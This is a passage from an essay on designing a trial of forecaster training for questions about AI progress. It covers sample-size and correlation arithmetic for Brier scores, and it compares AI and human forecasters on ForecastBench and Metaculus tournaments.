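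Organisers also score a no-change rule and a trend rule. For capital spending, the no-change rule repeats last quarter's figure and the trend rule extends the past year's growth. Each rule's forecast range is based on its errors in earlier quarters. For laws, the no-change forecast is that none will pass. If legislators passed six AI laws of a given kind in the past two years, the trend forecast is 1.5 in the next six months, which implies a 78% chance of at least one (1 − e^−1.5, if the laws pass independently). Forecasters could improve a lot with practice and still be less accurate than the trend rule, in which case calculating the trend would be more useful than the training.

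Scoring of the final test should wait until every deadline has passed, because an early count of the bills would contain too many yeses. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in tests of AI forecasters that used old questions. In at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another, a forecaster could work out the answer just from knowing that the question had already resolved.

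Dropout is a bigger danger. About half of the experts left the persuasion tournament early. If the weakest forecasters leave the practice groups, the people who remain will look skilled even if practice did nothing. Organisers should therefore pay everyone to take the final test, including people who stopped practising, and compare the groups as originally assigned.

At 15 minutes per forecast and five minutes per review, practice takes about 27 hours and the test another ten. Paying 300 people $30 an hour would cost about $250,000, excluding staff and prizes.

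### Why it takes 660 questions to tell 70% from 60%

Suppose the true chance of every event in a set is 70%. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for saying 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Score for saying 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Advantage of saying 70% | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

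The better forecaster gains 0.07 on seven questions out of ten and loses 0.13 on the other three, for an average gain of 0.01. The two possible results are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.0917, about nine times the average gain.

A standard test accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a real one. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which gives

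n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 660 independent questions.

This is about eight times the 80 questions needed to notice that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen only 60% of the time. Forecasts of 70% and 60% score equally well if 65% of the events happen, so the test has to distinguish a rate of 70% from one of 65%. Halving the gap from 10 points to 5 quadruples the number of questions needed. Raising the chance of detecting the difference from about 50% to 80% doubles it again.

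Larger errors are much easier to detect. If the better forecaster is right about the probability p and the other is off by d, the number of questions is roughly

n = 31.4 × p(1 − p) / d²

Seventy-three questions are enough if the worse forecaster says 40%, an error of 30 percentage points instead of ten. This is encouraging for AI, where good forecasters have sometimes been wrong by that much. But the final test has only 40 questions, and the formula assumes that the questions are independent.

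### When one event decides many questions

Suppose the answers to all 40 test questions depend partly on whether a much stronger model comes out by June, which has a 50% chance. Each question has an 80% chance of a yes if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The honest forecast is 50% for every question, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the model will come out and says 80% every time can expect to score 0.16 if it does and 0.52 if it doesn't. That averages 0.34, which is much worse than 0.25, but this forecaster will still beat the honest one in about half of all years.

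Paleka and colleagues make the same point about American politics. A forecaster who assumed in 2023 that a particular candidate would win the 2024 presidential election, and answered every question about 2025 on that assumption, would have had a much better chance of topping a leaderboard than a calibrated forecaster.

In the example of the new model, any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.36. By the formula for correlated errors, the 40 questions carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and 4,000 questions would carry only as much as 2.8. Even with a correlation of 0.05, a set of any size would carry no more information than 20 independent questions, far short of 660.

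Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing test questions whose outcomes have different causes. A new model may raise every benchmark score in a month, but it has less effect on next quarter's capital spending, which companies have mostly planned already, or on a bill in committee. Before the trial, organisers should group the questions that depend on the same event and count each group as roughly one observation. Repeating the test in later years would help more than adding questions to the first one, particularly if the pace of AI progress changes in the meantime.

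Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying AI forecasters with *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times, which they can't do with a year of AI progress. Human forecasters could practise this way and get hundreds of independent results, though organisers would have to show that skill at forecasting a game carries over to forecasting AI.

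### What more forecasters can fix

Recruiting more people does help with one kind of error. Take two groups of three people who forecast the same event.

| Forecasts | Average score if it happens | Average score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.117 | 0.517 |
| 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.097 | 0.497 |

Both groups have an average forecast of 70%, but the second group's scores are better by 0.02 whatever the outcome. This is because the average score of a group's members equals the score of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. If practice makes people's forecasts less erratic, researchers can measure the benefit with enough participants, without needing hundreds of outcomes.

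How many depends on how much people's average scores vary. If the standard deviation is 0.05, which is only a guess, each group needs

2 × (2.8 × 0.05 / 0.02)² ≈ 98 people

to detect a gain of 0.02, or 392 people to detect a gain of 0.01. Those are about the gains that an hour of training produced in the Good Judgment Project. A good baseline test reduces these numbers, because researchers can allow for how skilled people were at the start. If the test explained 40% of the variation in final scores, 59 people per group would be enough for the larger gain and 235 for the smaller. A trial with 300 people could therefore detect a gain of 0.02 in this kind of accuracy but would probably miss one of 0.01.

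Adding more people to a group can't fix an error that the whole group shares. Suppose practice moves a group's average forecast from 60% to the correct 70% without changing the scatter. On 40 independent questions, the unpractised group would still score better 19% of the time, even with a million people in each group, because luck in the outcomes affects everyone at once. Reaching 660 questions would take more than 16 rounds of the test.

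The organisers should therefore report changes in the scatter of forecasts separately from changes in their average. They should also check which questions any gain came from. If the AI group did better only on questions where growth beat its trend, and worse on the rest, its members may just have learned to forecast higher numbers.

### Can AI already do this better?

A participant in the final test might ask an AI for the answers. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the probability at 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know for years whether these forecasts were right, but their close agreement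 weakens the case for spending 27 hours practising.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of yes-or-no questions. "Dataset questions" are about official statistics, stock prices and similar series, and "market questions" come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

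A system can be statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and still be less accurate. The institute tested whether superforecasters were more accurate than each system and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence that superforecasters are ahead, but a real difference tested on too few questions could also produce it. The institute describes parity as likely, not certain.

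Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published any results by early December.

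Good Judgment would also like the superforecasters to work as they normally do. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* estimates that about eight people answered each question in 2024, without teams, while its own projects use at least 16 people who discuss and update their forecasts. The company sells those forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the difference in method is real. (Its warning about early claims of parity was fair too. Four DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and three of them had dropped below by April.)

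Another weakness of market questions is that AI systems can see the market's price. ForecastBench's managers found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price they started from. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and their near tie may show mainly that both stayed close to a good price. In a trial of practice, organisers should hide other people's forecasts until everyone has answered.

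### The same questions at the same time

Metaculus avoids most of these problems. It gives the same new questions to ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and to AI systems, and it hides the Pros' forecasts from the AI systems. It forms an AI team by picking the ten strongest systems based on their results on other questions, then combines their forecasts. To compare the teams, it subtracts the Pros' log score from the AI team's and multiplies the difference by 100. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists all six seasons.

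| Season | AI team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros have led every season, but their lead has almost disappeared. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros each beat every AI system, and by summer only four did.

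The spring season illustrates the sample-size problem. Metaculus reported a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37 for the score of −1.25, based on 99 shared questions. That implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the true gap were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 1,650 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take nearly 17 seasons, and AI systems will have changed completely long before then.

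Rankings of individuals are even less stable. The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, has about 50 questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from Preseen came third. Partway through the summer season, only four of the spring's top ten, two humans and two AI systems, were in the top ten again, and another Preseen system had fallen to 40th. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

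Top AI systems and top human forecasters now seem too close to separate on general questions. Good Judgment reasonably demands that the two be compared on the same questions, at the same time and under the same rules, and Metaculus comes close to meeting that demand. Hatch correctly replies that Pros are not Good Judgment Superforecasters, but using Superforecasters instead seems unlikely to restore the large lead the Pros had in 2025.

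### Accuracy on AI questions alone

Neither the institute's July announcement nor Metaculus's spring analysis gives separate scores for AI questions. The evidence on those questions is more scattered, and it suggests that both humans and machines do worse on them.

Alexander, who had talked to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, these forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

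In Todd's review of the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, also overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, which would mean that a change expected after 12 months took 16. But the scenario underestimated how much the leading AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

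Some of AI forecasters' problems may come from the instructions people give them. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own AI systems include the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". Sempere worried that short-term questions would teach people the same habit of expecting slow change. That habit works well on elections and wars. Nobody has shown how much it hurts on AI questions, but it would be easy to test the systems without the reminder.

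### Is it still worth training people?

If people only want accurate answers to ordinary short-term questions, the case for training humans is already weak and getting weaker. Alexander thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. A cheap AI system could easily outperform every participant before the end of a trial with eight months of practice and several more months of waiting.

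AI questions are a better target for training because the experts, the superforecasters and the AI systems have all made large errors in the same direction, which people could learn to correct. A one-sentence rule such as "expect more progress than you think", whether taught to people or added to an AI system's instructions, isn't enough because it would have made forecasts worse on other questions. As Todd notes, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The skill worth practising is recognising which questions need the correction, and it's not clear that people or AI systems can do this yet.

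People may also keep an advantage on conditional questions. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was improving at them but was still behind top superforecasters.

Forecasters also need to know when to trust an AI system's forecast. Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. One gave it 1% and the other 2.2%. Many of his allies are working for such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He may be right, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his views. Someone with a forecasting record on AI questions would have some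 basis for deciding whether to trust the systems.

The trial could test this directly. After the 300 people have given their own answers to the test questions, organisers would show them an AI system's forecast, made on the same day with the same page of facts, and let them make one more forecast. Scoring the AI system alone would provide a comparison of humans and AI on AI questions. Scoring the final forecasts would show whether people improve on the machine. If the AI says 30% and a participant raises it to 40%, she gains 0.13 if the event happens and loses 0.07 if it doesn't, so the change helps on average only if the true chance is above 35%. A practised group might be less accurate than the AI and still make better corrections to it than an unpractised group. (Detecting corrections this small would again take hundreds of questions.)

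### Questions that need a research project

The most useful AI questions may not suit a 15-minute forecast. Suppose an AI company plans to stay ahead of its rivals so that it can handle the most dangerous stage of development itself. A good estimate of whether the plan would work could persuade the company to keep or drop it. But making one would require studying what the rivals are likely to do, how long a lead might last, which safety methods would be ready, and how governments would react. That would take months, much of it spent finding out what is already true.

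Tournaments organise this kind of work badly. A hundred people competing on one question will mostly read the same few articles, and the scoring gives them little reason to share what they find. A research team would divide up the subject, check each other's claims and keep the results for the next question. AI systems can do this cheaply and don't need prizes to cooperate, so the case for research projects partly supports giving the work to AI. However, their good scores on short questions don't show that they can do this work well. Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general.

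A question set can include a small version of such a project. After the final test, organisers could put people into teams of four from the same practice group, give every team the same large question and 30 hours, and ask for a report and ten short-term forecasts that follow from its argument. Organisers would score the forecasts against what happened, and outside experts would rate the reports without knowing which group wrote them. However, experts who share a mistaken view of AI would reward reports that repeat it. If the AI practice group did better on the 40 test questions but wrote no better reports, the organisers would know that its skill had carried over to new quick questions but not to the larger project.
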